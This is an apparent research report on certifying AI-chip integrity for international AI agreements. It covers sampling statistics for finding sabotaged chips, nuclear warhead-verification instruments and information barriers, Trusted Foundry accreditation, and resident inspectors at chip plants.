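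Even 300 tests would take 30,000 days of microscope time if each covered a whole AI chip, at 100 layers per chip and a day per layer. A laboratory with 100 fast microscopes would need 300 days. If they scanned only a one-square-millimetre module containing the root of trust, at about three hours per chip, the inspectors could photograph all 300 with a single microscope in under six weeks, but they would learn nothing about the rest of each chip.

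If 300 chips sampled from 100,000 all match the reference layout, inspectors would very likely have found a bad chip had there been 1,000 of them. This doesn't mean that the other 99,700 are good with 95 percent probability. Suppose the Verifier initially thought the Prover was equally likely to have planted 1,000 bad chips or none. A clean sample should lower its estimate of the probability that the Prover planted them from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If the Verifier had instead thought one bad chip and none were equally likely, the same sample would lower the estimate only to 49.9 percent.

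*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a similar calculation for its proposal to run extensive tests on a small random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If an attacker tried to slip 1,000 compromised devices past this check, the sample would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one. (A footnote mistakenly describes this expression as the chance that the sample includes none.) An attacker who did this three times would have a 95 percent chance of getting caught at least once. A single attempt with ten compromised devices would have only a 1 percent chance of being caught.

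The figure of 63 percent also assumes that testing always exposes a compromised device. Because detailed imaging is expensive, the paper suggests that inspectors might image only some of the sampled devices. If they imaged one in ten, the chance of imaging at least one of the 1,000 compromised devices would fall below 10 percent. The other tests might still expose a compromised device, but probably not one with a well-hidden trojan.

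### When the test misses bad chips

Inspectors have to select a bad item and then recognise it. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* (2022) describes a course in which safeguards inspectors can see how both probabilities affect a sampling plan. If a test recognises a bad chip with probability q, the formula becomes:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)) / q

Suppose a test recognises half of the bad chips it is used on, and inspectors want to be 95 percent confident of finding at least one. They would have to test about 600 chips if the run contained 1,000 bad ones and about 52,000 if it contained ten. With fewer than five bad chips, they could not reach that confidence even by testing every chip. When many chips are bad, then, the main drawback of a mediocre test is the cost of testing more chips.

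Using a sample to vouch for the rest of the chips assumes that the test misses bad chips independently of one another. A speck of dust that hides a changed cell on one chip probably won't hide it on the next. But if the saboteur chooses a change that the microscope can't show, the test will miss it on every chip, however many inspectors sample. The invisible inversions that Dorschel and colleagues described might be such a change.

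Using several kinds of test would help. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees proposes that inspectors feed sampled devices unusual inputs, check that the devices disable themselves when tampered with, and photograph their circuits. It also suggests giving randomly selected devices to outside security researchers, who may try methods that neither government thought of. Each production line's chips would go to different testing facilities at random, so a saboteur who controlled one facility couldn't be sure it would receive the altered chips.

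### Every chip, one wafer or one chip

If somebody altered the design or the layout before manufacture, every chip has the fault, and one adequate test is enough to detect it. The IAEA's formula would still give a sample size of three, because it is a poor approximation when most of the items are defective. According to the manual, detection is certain once the sample is larger than the number of good items, which is zero here.

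This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* can reasonably suggest that inspectors confirm the design on only a small number of randomly selected chips, though it adds that they may need to do so many times during development. A small sample should also be enough to catch a false claim about performance. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could delayer a chip and work out how many operations it performs per clock cycle. Other chips made to the same layout should give the same result.

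A foundry could alter only some of the chips by using a changed mask for part of the run, such as a single wafer carrying 60 large chips. To be 95 percent sure of finding at least one of those 60 among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to test 4,871 chosen at random. If they know which wafer each chip came from, they can test one chip from each of the 1,667 wafers and be certain of including one from the altered wafer. This method requires wafer records that the foundry cannot falsify, and it would fail if the foundry could alter individual chips on a wafer.

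When inspectors don't know how a saboteur would distribute the bad chips, they can test the same fraction of every batch. The chance of missing all the bad chips is then practically the same whether the saboteur puts 1,000 in one batch or ten in each of a hundred. The IAEA's manual makes a similar point about thieves who spread a loss over several kinds of material. It also treats the inspection as a game where the thief picks the items least likely to reveal the theft and the inspectors choose their sample sizes in response. This gives almost the same sample sizes as the simple formula.

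Someone could alter or replace just one chip after manufacture. How many they would target depends on what they want the chips to do.

### How many bad chips matter

Nuclear inspectors can calculate d from the amount of material a bomb requires. The parties to an AI agreement would have to calculate it separately for each violation they want to prevent. According to the paper on hardware-enabled guarantees, breaking rules on developing AI models would require many compromised chips. Breaking rules on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or on deployment would require only a few, though larger violations would need more. Extracting a powerful model from the protected system might require only one chip.

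To hide a large training run under Shavit's scheme, the Prover would have to compromise nearly all of the chips in it, since any chip left intact would hold records that the inspectors could check. If the run needed 10,000 chips out of 100,000, testing 30 chips would give the inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding a compromised one.

Baker considers a stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than current production. If a violation required 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If it required 10,000, they would have to examine about 580,000. For comparison, Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine roughly 140,000 items a year and verify 25,000 seals. He considers the burden on chip inspectors tolerable given the size of the economy that so many chips would imply. But if each examination destroyed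 a $30,000 chip, 580,000 examinations would cost about $17 billion a year in chips alone.

For fine-tuning and deployment, about ten bad chips may be enough to matter, and detecting that many in a run of 100,000 would take about 26,000 tests. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees proposes forcing the saboteur to use more by giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch. If a Prover receives a random tenth of the 100,000 chips and needs ten bad ones, about 100 in the whole run would have to be bad for it to receive ten on average. Inspectors could detect that many with 2,952 tests. If the Prover needed just one bad chip and wanted to be 95 percent sure of receiving one, it would have to get 29 into the run, which inspectors could detect with fewer than 10,000 tests.

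Random allocation requires a common pool of chips. If a state's own plant supplied all of that state's data centres and nobody else's, every bad chip would reach the Prover however the plant shuffled them. To stop an attacker who needs only a few devices, the paper relies on much more than sampling. It argues that the attacker would have to tamper with several factory machines without the overseers noticing, and also defeat the random assignment of chips to testing facilities. That may well be very difficult, but the difficulty depends on how closely the overseers can watch the plant.

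A single bad device could defeat the scheme if, for example, it held a key that the Verifier trusts or belonged to the small secured cluster used to decide whether a training record is genuine. Sampling can work for such devices if the parties need only a few. If they need ten, they could order 200, choose ten at random to keep, and delayer the other 190. If a saboteur had altered one of the 200, there would be a 5 percent chance that it was among the ten kept. Altering more would lower the saboteur's chances, since the sabotage would go undetected only if every altered device were among the ten.

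Photographing only one square millimetre of each of the 190 devices would take a single microscope about 24 days. A reviewer would also need about 190 mornings to check the flagged images at the error rate assumed earlier. To give 100,000 AI chips the same protection, the parties would have to make 2 million and destroy 1.9 million, worth $57 billion.

Even then, the test could not reveal a copied key or a change that delayering can't show. But the parties could be fairly confident, without opening any of the ten devices, that each was free of the changes delayering can show.

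Premise 2's demand for assurance about each unit is therefore too strong for some treaty chips. To rule out a large-scale secret training run, the Verifier needs to know only that there are fewer bad chips than the run would require, and it can learn this by sampling. The premise holds as stated for a device that could defeat the scheme by itself.

### Drawing the sample and guarding the rest

These calculations assume that the inspectors draw the sample at random after manufacture. If the foundry knew in advance which chips the inspectors would open, it could make those chips perfectly and alter others. The host also can't be allowed to choose the sample or replace the chosen chips on the way to the laboratory.

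Inspectors can select only chips that are on their list, so the list has to be complete. If the plant made 100,000 chips and declared 99,000, testing every declared chip would reveal nothing about the other 1,000. The counting methods from missile plants are therefore useful for certification too, because the inspectors could use an accurate count at the exit to check how many chips should be on the list.

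Nuclear inspectors have also found ways to stop operators from preparing for inspections. According to the IAEA, operators of some fuel plants submit production data to an electronic "mailbox" almost as soon as they have it, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice. A chip plant could similarly record each chip's identifier as soon as it finished the chip. Baker suggests also requiring data centres and storage sites to keep chips for a minimum time before shipping them on. Otherwise, an operator could claim that the chip an inspector asked to see had left the day before.

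The remaining chips need an unbroken chain of custody, because the test results apply only to the run as it was when inspectors drew the sample. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at the same time so that a state can't move the same material between them and have inspectors count it twice. Chips are much easier to move than nuclear fuel, and a Prover might try to show inspectors the same few good chips at several data centres.

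*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China when the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm. Checking the serial numbers of a random sample would not have exposed the replicas if the stickers matched the records. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also check that the equipment works, look for signs that somebody has moved the labels, and confirm the identity of the people who meet them.

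Sampling could continue after the chips enter service. Baker proposes random inspections for tampering at data centres and storage sites, and the paper on hardware-enabled guarantees proposes a registry so that inspectors know where to find each device. Avellar and Grunewald consider asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, to check that exported chips are still where they should be. A laboratory could also delayer a returned chip to find changes made after it left the plant. The owner would lose that chip, and might first want to be sure that its memory held no trace of a valuable model.

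## How arms control has certified its own instruments

An owner who returns a used chip for delayering may worry about what its memory still holds. Arms-control specialists have struggled with a similar conflict since the late 1980s, because they would like to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine before its owner dismantles it. An instrument could do this by measuring the warhead's radiation, but the readings would reveal the amount and arrangement of the plutonium or uranium inside, which nuclear-armed states keep secret. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on an instrument whose readings they could not see, in a building owned by the state they were checking.

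Inspectors at missile and nuclear plants mostly counted items and identified their types. But anyone who can tamper with an instrument's electronics can fake its result, so the people who planned warhead inspections had to address directly whether their instruments could be trusted.

### What each side has to rule out

The host owns the warhead and the building. Under an AI agreement, the Prover would be in the host's position and the inspectors would work for the Verifier. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes what the two sides have to do before they can use an instrument. The inspectors carry out equipment authentication to satisfy themselves that the instrument reports the true state of the item it measures, and the host carries out host certification to satisfy itself that the instrument will not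 leak secrets. Certifying a chip's integrity is closer to equipment authentication than to host certification.

The host worries that an instrument hides a transmitter or memory, and the inspectors worry that it hides a switch that forces a pass. Alexander Glaser, who studies warhead verification at Princeton, told Princeton University (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

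Either worry would be fairly easy to settle alone. If the host had no secrets to protect, the inspectors could bring their own instrument, and if the host had nobody to convince, it could build one itself. But MacArthur and his colleagues point out that each side will insist on being the last to examine the instrument in private, because a private examination is also a chance to alter it. The host also has good reason to keep the inspectors from examining the instrument after the measurement, when it may still contain traces of the readings.

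On paper the host has the stronger claim, because it requires total confidence that nothing will leak, while the inspectors require only "appropriate" confidence in the result. MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons why this is less lopsided than it looks. Most treaties are reciprocal, so the host will later be an inspector and has some reason to behave well, and either side can veto the design. Reciprocity probably discourages petty obstruction more than it deters a state that has decided to cheat and expects to get away with it.

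### A green light or a red light

The usual proposal is an information barrier, meaning hardware, software and procedures that surround the detector and release only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Designers have tried two ways of deciding what passes. An attribute system checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. A template system compares the object's radiation with a record from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

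That accepted warhead has the same role as a golden chip, and a false one would undermine every later comparison. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, suggest picking the warhead at random from a missile or other delivery system while inspectors watch. The two sides must then store the template securely, because it also contains secrets.

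An information barrier protects the host's secrets but makes it harder for inspectors to trust the instrument. A box containing only a battery and a green lamp would show the same result as a genuine instrument that had detected a warhead. The Soviet objections to the CargoScan X-ray machine in 1990 arose from a milder version of this conflict, since the American inspectors at Votkinsk could see the image.

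Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began work on one of the earliest barriers, CIVET, in the late 1980s. In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how the agency might verify material from dismantled weapons. American laboratories built a system for it that measured six attributes, using four computers to collect data from the detectors and a fifth to combine the data. One of its successors ran a version of Windows XP. According to Kütt and Glaser, most of these projects' designers named simplicity as a goal, but with a few exceptions they failed to achieve it.

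Some evidence suggests that rivals can agree on how to build such a device. *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System*, a technical report on one American system, credits members of Russian delegations with helping to develop the approach behind it. But MacArthur and his colleagues classify that system as "host-driven", meaning the host designs, builds and certifies the equipment, then gives the inspectors a chance to authenticate it, often under tight restrictions.

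### Choosing one copy and opening another

MacArthur and his colleagues propose a procedure that lets the host keep its last private look without leaving the inspectors to take its word:

1. The two sides design the instrument together. Neither may include a "black box", which is any part or procedure that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies that none of them will leak secrets.
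3. The inspectors choose at random which copy the two sides will use and take at least one other copy home. The two sides put any remaining copies under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspectors examine their copy in their own laboratory. They can run any test they like on it and check that it exactly matches the documented design.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together in the host's building.
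6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The host examines every copy before anyone knows which one the inspectors will take apart. If the host tampers with some of them, it risks sending the evidence to a foreign laboratory. The inspectors are never alone with the copy chosen for use, so they have no chance to plant anything in it. The copy they take apart has never been near a warhead, so it contains no secrets.

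The host's chance of cheating undetected depends heavily on how many copies the inspectors open. Suppose the host provides ten copies and the inspectors use one. If they open only one of the others, a host that doctors five has a 28 percent chance that they will use a doctored copy and open a good one. If they open all nine of the others, the host's best chance is 10 percent, which it gets by doctoring a single copy. Both figures assume that the laboratory always recognises a doctored copy.

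The procedure also fails if the host can replace the chosen copy overnight. Both sides therefore have to maintain a chain of custody, the host from the moment it certifies the copies and the inspectors from the moment they choose. This is much harder for the inspectors, who are guests in the building. MacArthur and his colleagues suggest enclosures that show whether anyone has opened them, and large indicator lights and windows in the cabinets so inspectors can easily see what is inside.

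They acknowledge a weakness in the joint test in step 5. Ideally the inspectors would test the instrument with a source of known composition without the host knowing which source was in the machine. But a realistic source would contain kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the host would control it, so the host would almost certainly know. A hidden switch could then make the instrument give correct readings during the test and false ones afterwards, much as a trojan stays idle during a chip's factory tests. A generator that imitated the detector's electrical pulses could test everything except the detector, though nobody had examined this option in detail.

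In 2012 MacArthur and his colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host would allow. They also wrote that how random selection would work in practice was poorly understood, and that it could become cumbersome and expensive. More importantly, they assumed that both parties were committed to the agreement. Random selection still works without that assumption, since a cheating host cannot predict what will be chosen. Joint design is more vulnerable, because a cheating host could argue for a component with a weakness that only it knew about.

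### What Britain and Norway learned

In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to develop an information barrier together. In *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two governments describe a small battery-powered instrument with a germanium detector and an electronic unit. It shows a green light if it detects enough of the declared radioactive material and a red light if it does not, then immediately deletes the data. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype from the joint design, and two Norwegian institutes built another.

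The designers applied the idea of choosing and opening to parts of the instrument, which saved the cost of whole spare instruments. They built it from standard commercial components in modules that plugged together. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then take the original away to examine. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which was the one they would most like to examine.

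The two countries tried out both prototypes in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling one of its last ten bombs, and Britain sending the inspectors from "Luvania". The bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of plutonium. Both instruments worked. However, Torland supplied all the equipment in the high-security area, its staff took the measurements under the inspectors' supervision, and the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment. The exercise tested inspection procedures well, but it gave little evidence about whether a hostile host could have rigged the instruments.

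A second exercise, held in Britain in December 2010 with inspectors from Norway this time, uncovered a problem that authentication alone would not solve. The host refused to describe how its warhead containers were built or share plans of the building, so the inspectors could not judge whether the host might fool the detector from outside, and they never agreed on a way to use it. Even a detector that works perfectly can measure the wrong thing. Similarly, uncompromised treaty chips would not help against a Prover's secret stock of other chips.

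In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments describe a later version that measured real plutonium. It determined whether the plutonium was weapon grade by checking whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. They tested it in autumn 2012 on samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They then improved the calculations and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

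They also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is a high-level language that a compiler translates into the instrument's binary code, while assembly code corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions. Ada is easier for a person to read, but an inspector who relies on it also has to trust the compiler, much as someone who checks a chip's design has to trust the software that turns it into a layout.

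In 2015 the two governments still called the instrument a research tool and expected it to be hard to deploy. They described authenticating the equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and keeping custody of it afterwards, as elaborate and time-consuming. They had also come to think that whether a technical solution worked would depend heavily on the treaty and the site. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) reported that delegates from other countries had warned at a 2011 workshop that a real inspection might be more hostile than the cooperative exercises.

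The published design later turned out to have ordinary flaws. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) re-examined data from the plutonium samples. Their preliminary results included a few discrepancies in how the software fitted peaks in the radiation spectrum, and they found that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied whether other radioactive sources could spoil the result. Three of the four authors worked at Norwegian institutions that had taken part in the project. If the partners were still finding such problems years later, a joint review of a treaty chip could also miss a good deal, which is a reason to publish the design so outsiders can examine it too.

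### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser argue that the underlying difficulty is a lack of trust in the electronics. By their account, nobody had demonstrated a viable system after thirty years of work, because no system had satisfied both the host and the inspectors. In 2015 their group had built a prototype with very few components, but its modern processor was proprietary and ran Linux. For its successor, the IBX II, they used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose MOS 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s.

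The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while an AI chip can have 40 billion. Kütt and Glaser think the old chip is easier to trust, partly because such a weak processor has very little room for hidden functions. They also think it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw that would defeat a measurement nobody had yet specified. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that perhaps no other processor is better understood at that level.

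The IBX II works as a template system. When a gamma ray strikes a crystal of sodium iodide, the detector produces a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. One of two custom circuit boards measures the pulse, and the computer sorts it into one of 256 channels. After 262,144 pulses, which take two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, the program merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template:

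χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (M − T)² / T

Here M is the number of pulses measured in a bin and T is the number in the template. If the template has 20,000 pulses in a bin, chance alone typically moves the count by about 141, which adds roughly 1 to the total. A count that is off by 1,000 adds 50. An object passes if the total stays below a threshold the two sides have negotiated.

Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to make a false one. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly distinct. For the demonstration they arbitrarily set the threshold at 100. They also compared spectra from the old computer and a modern detector system and found essentially the same performance. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, so a patient inspector could read all of it.

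These results show that a 1-megahertz processor can do the arithmetic, but the test used no plutonium and nobody tried to cheat. The argument from age also has a gap, because manufacturers still produce the 6502. A host could put a modern circuit in an old-looking package, so inspectors would have to establish that each chip was genuine. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine methods for this, such as X-ray microscopy or proof of a part's age or origin. A separate chip in the instrument converts the pulses into numbers, and anyone who wanted to falsify the measurement might prefer to tamper with that chip, since every reading passes through it.

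Checking the processor should be fairly easy. The 6502 was made with 8-micrometre technology, so a typical feature would be four to seven pixels wide in Huang's infrared photographs, which are far too coarse for a modern chip. If the package exposed the back of the silicon, inspectors might be able to check the actual chip they were about to use, without opening any others.

### Sharing instruments with a plant operator

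The IAEA faces a milder version of the problem every day. It usually brings its own instruments to nuclear plants, but sometimes it shares equipment with the operator to save money and space. The operator then knows exactly how the equipment performs and may have direct access to the data. Experts looking for weaknesses in safeguards equipment assume that the adversary is the plant's operator, supported by its government.

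Under IAEA rules, sharing an instrument is an exception that must be justified, and the head of the agency's safeguards department must approve each arrangement. The agency wants to be involved while the plant and the instrument are still in development, so that the designers can build in what it needs for authentication. Its experts analyse an instrument's vulnerabilities before authorising it, and again for the particular way the two parties will share it. If the equipment falls short of the requirements, the parties must agree on extra measures to compensate.

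This approach is more forgiving than the search for a perfect information barrier. The IAEA can accept it because an operator's instrument is only one source of evidence, alongside seals, cameras, samples and accounts. An AI agreement that combined chips with several other verification methods might also work even if inspectors had not fully authenticated some of the chips.

### Accrediting the factory

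The US Defense Department needs to trust the chips in its own weapons, and it has long relied on vetting the companies that make the chips. Under its Trusted Foundry programme, the department's Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits companies that meet a set of criteria. The programme has advertised protection against counterfeits, backdoors and "other deliberate mischief", and at one point listed 49 accredited suppliers.

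The accreditation criteria concern how a company works. The department accredited a GlobalFoundries plant in Malta, New York, because the company had the security processes, equipment and oversight required to protect sensitive information and make chips securely, according to Evertiq's *US DoD accredits GF's fab in New York*. This fits the Defense Science Board's warning that nobody can add trust to a chip after fabrication. An accredited supplier can still make a bad chip, but a saboteur would first have to get past the supplier's people and procedures.

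The main drawback has been limited access to advanced technology. In 2017 the government had only one trusted foundry for its custom chips, and it was limited to features of 32 nanometres and larger, as Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*. IBM had run the plant until it sold its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015. The department was working on technologies that would let it treat any foundry as a trusted source, and hoped to use several leading plants by 2019.

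Under the alternative, which became known as quantifiable assurance, the department would rely on measurable evidence about the chips and how they were made. It could then use commercial plants at high volume, without classified facilities or staff with security clearances. But according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, the department told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until someone had proven that the method protected chips at least as well as a trusted foundry.

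The Defense Department has meanwhile continued to accredit suppliers. DMEA's director said the Malta plant would give the department the most advanced custom-chip technology available from an accredited supplier, Silicon Semiconductor reported. In October 2024 the chipmaker onsemi's plant in East Fishkill, New York, joined the list of accredited suppliers, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024). In March 2026 DMEA's website still offered that list, along with foundry services.

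A rival state would have little reason to accept an American accreditation, or the United States a Chinese one. The department can choose its suppliers, vet their employees and prosecute saboteurs, which an inspector from the other side of a treaty cannot do. Even with these powers, the department was unwilling to rely on evidence from the chips instead of trust in the factory until somebody had shown that the evidence was good enough. A Verifier would be asking for much the same proof without having those powers.

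### Borrowing the method for chips

Choosing one copy of a device and opening the others is the most useful method a chip treaty could borrow from warhead verification. The Prover can inspect every device in private before the choice, and the Verifier never has to touch a chip that has held a valuable model. Because the method uses up so many copies, it suits secured clusters and network taps better than AI chips.

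The warhead instruments were much easier to inspect, though. Britain and Norway could read the whole design and take any spare module apart, whereas a foundry's contracts may forbid a chip designer to show anyone the layout. The instruments' simplicity will also be hard to copy. A 6502 can sort 2,000 pulses a second, but a tap on the cables between AI chips would need a much faster and more complicated processor to handle billions of bits a second. The parties could keep the part that holds the keys simple and let untrusted hardware do most of the computing, provided that the simple part could check the results.

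The length of time a treaty chip must remain trustworthy may be the greater difficulty. A warhead instrument has to be trustworthy for only a few minutes while both sides watch, and the parties could then retire it. A treaty chip would stay in the Prover's building for years, and the seals and cameras protecting it would have to work the whole time.

Treaty chips have one advantage over warhead-inspection instruments, which is that their results are much harder to fake. Because nearly everything about a warhead is secret, the instrument shows inspectors only a single light, which they can't check against anything else. In Shavit's scheme, a rigged chip would have to produce a false record that still matched a training transcript.

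## What resident inspectors could contribute at a chip plant

Choosing one device at random and opening the others proves little if somebody can slip a different device into the set. The two sides could keep every copy of a warhead instrument in one room, but treaty chips would come out of a plant in batches of thousands, after months of work that outsiders rarely see. Several researchers have therefore proposed placing inspectors at the plants, though they differ on what the inspectors should look for.

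### Looking for missing chips

Most of the proposals put inspectors at chip plants to make sure no chips disappear. Shavit thinks it may be relatively easy to count the advanced AI chips the world makes, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. A consortium of governments would film the key machines, then follow each wafer to the plants that cut up and package the chips, which are less concentrated. The last holder of any missing wafer would be held responsible. A directory would list the owner of each finished chip.

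Baker describes in more detail how a state might obtain secret chips. A declared plant might report less than it makes, so inspectors would put instruments on the machines or their power supply, track the materials the plant buys, and monitor its exits. The plant might also hide extra machines, so inspectors would search for secret rooms and check what enters through the gate. A state could also build a secret plant, but satellites might spot the construction, and the companies that supply chip plants might notice the orders.

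*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre and ensure that no unmonitored supply chain arose. Any plant that inspectors could not feasibly monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If monitoring failed everywhere, governments could ban the production of new AI chips, according to notes on a closely related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It.

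The integrity of the chips hardly matters in this draft, because nobody would rely on what a chip reported about itself. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in declared data centres. Scher and colleagues chose this approach partly because they considered current chips too insecure for remote monitoring and thought better mechanisms were probably two to five years away.

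### Looking for altered chips

Baker also wants inspectors to catch tampering. They would check a sample of chips soon after production, in addition to the random inspections at data centres and storage sites described earlier. Cameras and human sources would back them up. Baker counts three layers of defence against tampering, compared with at least five against hiding chips. He is concerned with tampering on a very large scale, which random samples are good at finding.

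However, Baker leaves the methods for telling an altered chip from a good one to future research. In an appendix on the limits of the nuclear analogy, he writes that inspectors of an AI agreement may have to detect violations by examining code, hardware or models. Nuclear inspectors never had to do this, and he sees "no obvious analogues" in their work.

Shavit's proposal also depends on trustworthy chips, since his inspectors would rely on records that the chips keep. He asks for unchangeable identifiers and roots of trust that resist key extraction. But he calls supply-chain sabotage a major global issue and leaves a full solution outside the scope of his paper. As a partial step, he suggests roots of trust with open-source designs, which the Verifier could search for backdoors. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to use one called Caliptra. The Verifier would know from an open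 design what the foundry should make, but would still need evidence that the foundry had made it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate inspecting and continuously monitoring chip plants as highly feasible, and think governments could set this up in less than a year. Inspectors would use cameras and employee interviews to check that a plant was building the agreed features into its chips and making nothing unauthorised. The rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle, and it assumes that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

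Putting people and cameras in a factory seems feasible. Those people might not be able to confirm that the agreed features are in the silicon, which Scher and Thiergart list as a separate task. For that task, a small group of experts from each country would evaluate the design and test a few randomly chosen finished chips, under strict security to keep the design from leaking.

In *Part III* of their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose the most extensive oversight inside the factory. They rely on watching production at least as much as on their plan, described earlier, to test one device in a thousand. They focus mainly on the guarantee processor, a security chip that would sit beside an AI chip and check how the AI chip was used. An international body would keep cameras and staff at every plant involved, with, for example, one person from each major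 bloc present at all times. It would control access and screen the plant's employees for links to intelligence agencies. An independent party would test every guarantee processor. Where feasible, the international body would also lock manufacturing machines to the agreed design, so that nobody could make a different one without its authorisation.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version would probably leave production a harder target than the finished devices. This is plausible if the saboteur is an outsider or a few disloyal employees. It is less convincing if the plant belongs to the state under suspicion, because that state would hold most of the information needed for background checks, and the whole workforce might help deceive a few foreign inspectors. Aarne and Petrie sensibly suggest testing this by inviting intelligence agencies to sabotage the production process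 and rewarding them if they succeed. However, all of these proposals are paper studies, and none reports a trial at a working plant.

### What carries over from missile and nuclear plants

Some of the methods used at missile and nuclear plants would help with certifying the integrity of chips, some would help only with detecting missing chips, and the rest would help little with either.

| Element of the precedent | Finding missing chips | Certifying integrity |
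|---|---|---|
| Treaty right to stay at a plant, and reciprocity | Carries over | Carries over |
| Seals, cameras and chain of custody | Carry over | Carry over, to preserve the results of tests |
| Perimeter control | Carries over, but has to stop much smaller items | Does not carry over |
| Records of items | Carry over | Show only which chip somebody tested |
| Recognising a violation by looking | Distinguishes AI chips from other chips | Does not carry over |

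The right to stay at a plant carries over to chip plants because it does not depend on what the plant makes. States were slow to grant it in the nuclear case. Baker recounts that the IAEA at first inspected only research and experimental reactors, and that short-notice inspections would once have seemed an unacceptable infringement of sovereignty. Reciprocity helped there too. Other countries worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so nuclear-armed states volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. The United States might have to open its own chip plants to inspection if it wanted access to China's.

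Seals, cameras and custody records work as well on a box of wafers as on a can of plutonium. They can show that nobody has touched the box since a certain date, which is useful if someone has already established that the wafers inside are good.

Perimeter control would be harder than at a missile plant because the goods are so much smaller. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small for an SS-20. A finished wafer is 30 centimetres across and fits in a briefcase. At 60 large chips per wafer and $30,000 per chip, one wafer would be worth up to $1.8 million. A thief who wanted 10,000 chips would need 167 wafers, which fit into seven standard 25-wafer boxes. Guards would therefore have to check people and parcels as well as trucks. Someone would still have to cut up the stolen wafers and package the chips with memory before using them for AI. The notes on If Anyone Builds It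 recommend monitoring the production of that memory too, since two or three companies dominate it.

Item records carry over well to a chip plant, which, like a plutonium plant, could hide some of its output in its reported losses. Some chips on every wafer don't work, and the plant throws them away. If it makes 10,000 wafers of AI chips a month, the wafers have room for 600,000 chips. By reporting that 70 percent of them work when 72 percent do, the plant could hide 12,000 good chips a month. Inspectors can check these losses better than they could check plutonium losses, because they can count every position on every wafer and ask to see the rejects. Scher and colleagues would treat broken chips as working ones until the agreement's technical body had certified their destruction.

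The last element, recognising a violation by looking, worked at Votkinsk because an inspector could count a missile's stages. Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty's portals as a precedent for their draft, but acknowledge that chips are more complicated because it is difficult to tell what a chip does from its outward characteristics. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI chips are easy to tell apart from smartphone chips, even though some of the same processes produce both, because AI chips have large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An inspector with a little equipment could probably tell the two types apart, but that would not help to detect AI chips that had been altered.

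### Tying the tests to the shipment

Resident inspectors would contribute to integrity mainly by ensuring that the chips sent for laboratory testing represent the plant's normal output. A clean laboratory result means little if the plant made the sampled chips specially. Inspectors can rule this out by recording each wafer as it starts through the plant, then drawing the sample themselves after the last step at which the foundry could make a change. They would seal the sample for the laboratory and the remaining wafers for the packaging plant, where colleagues would record which chip went into which package.

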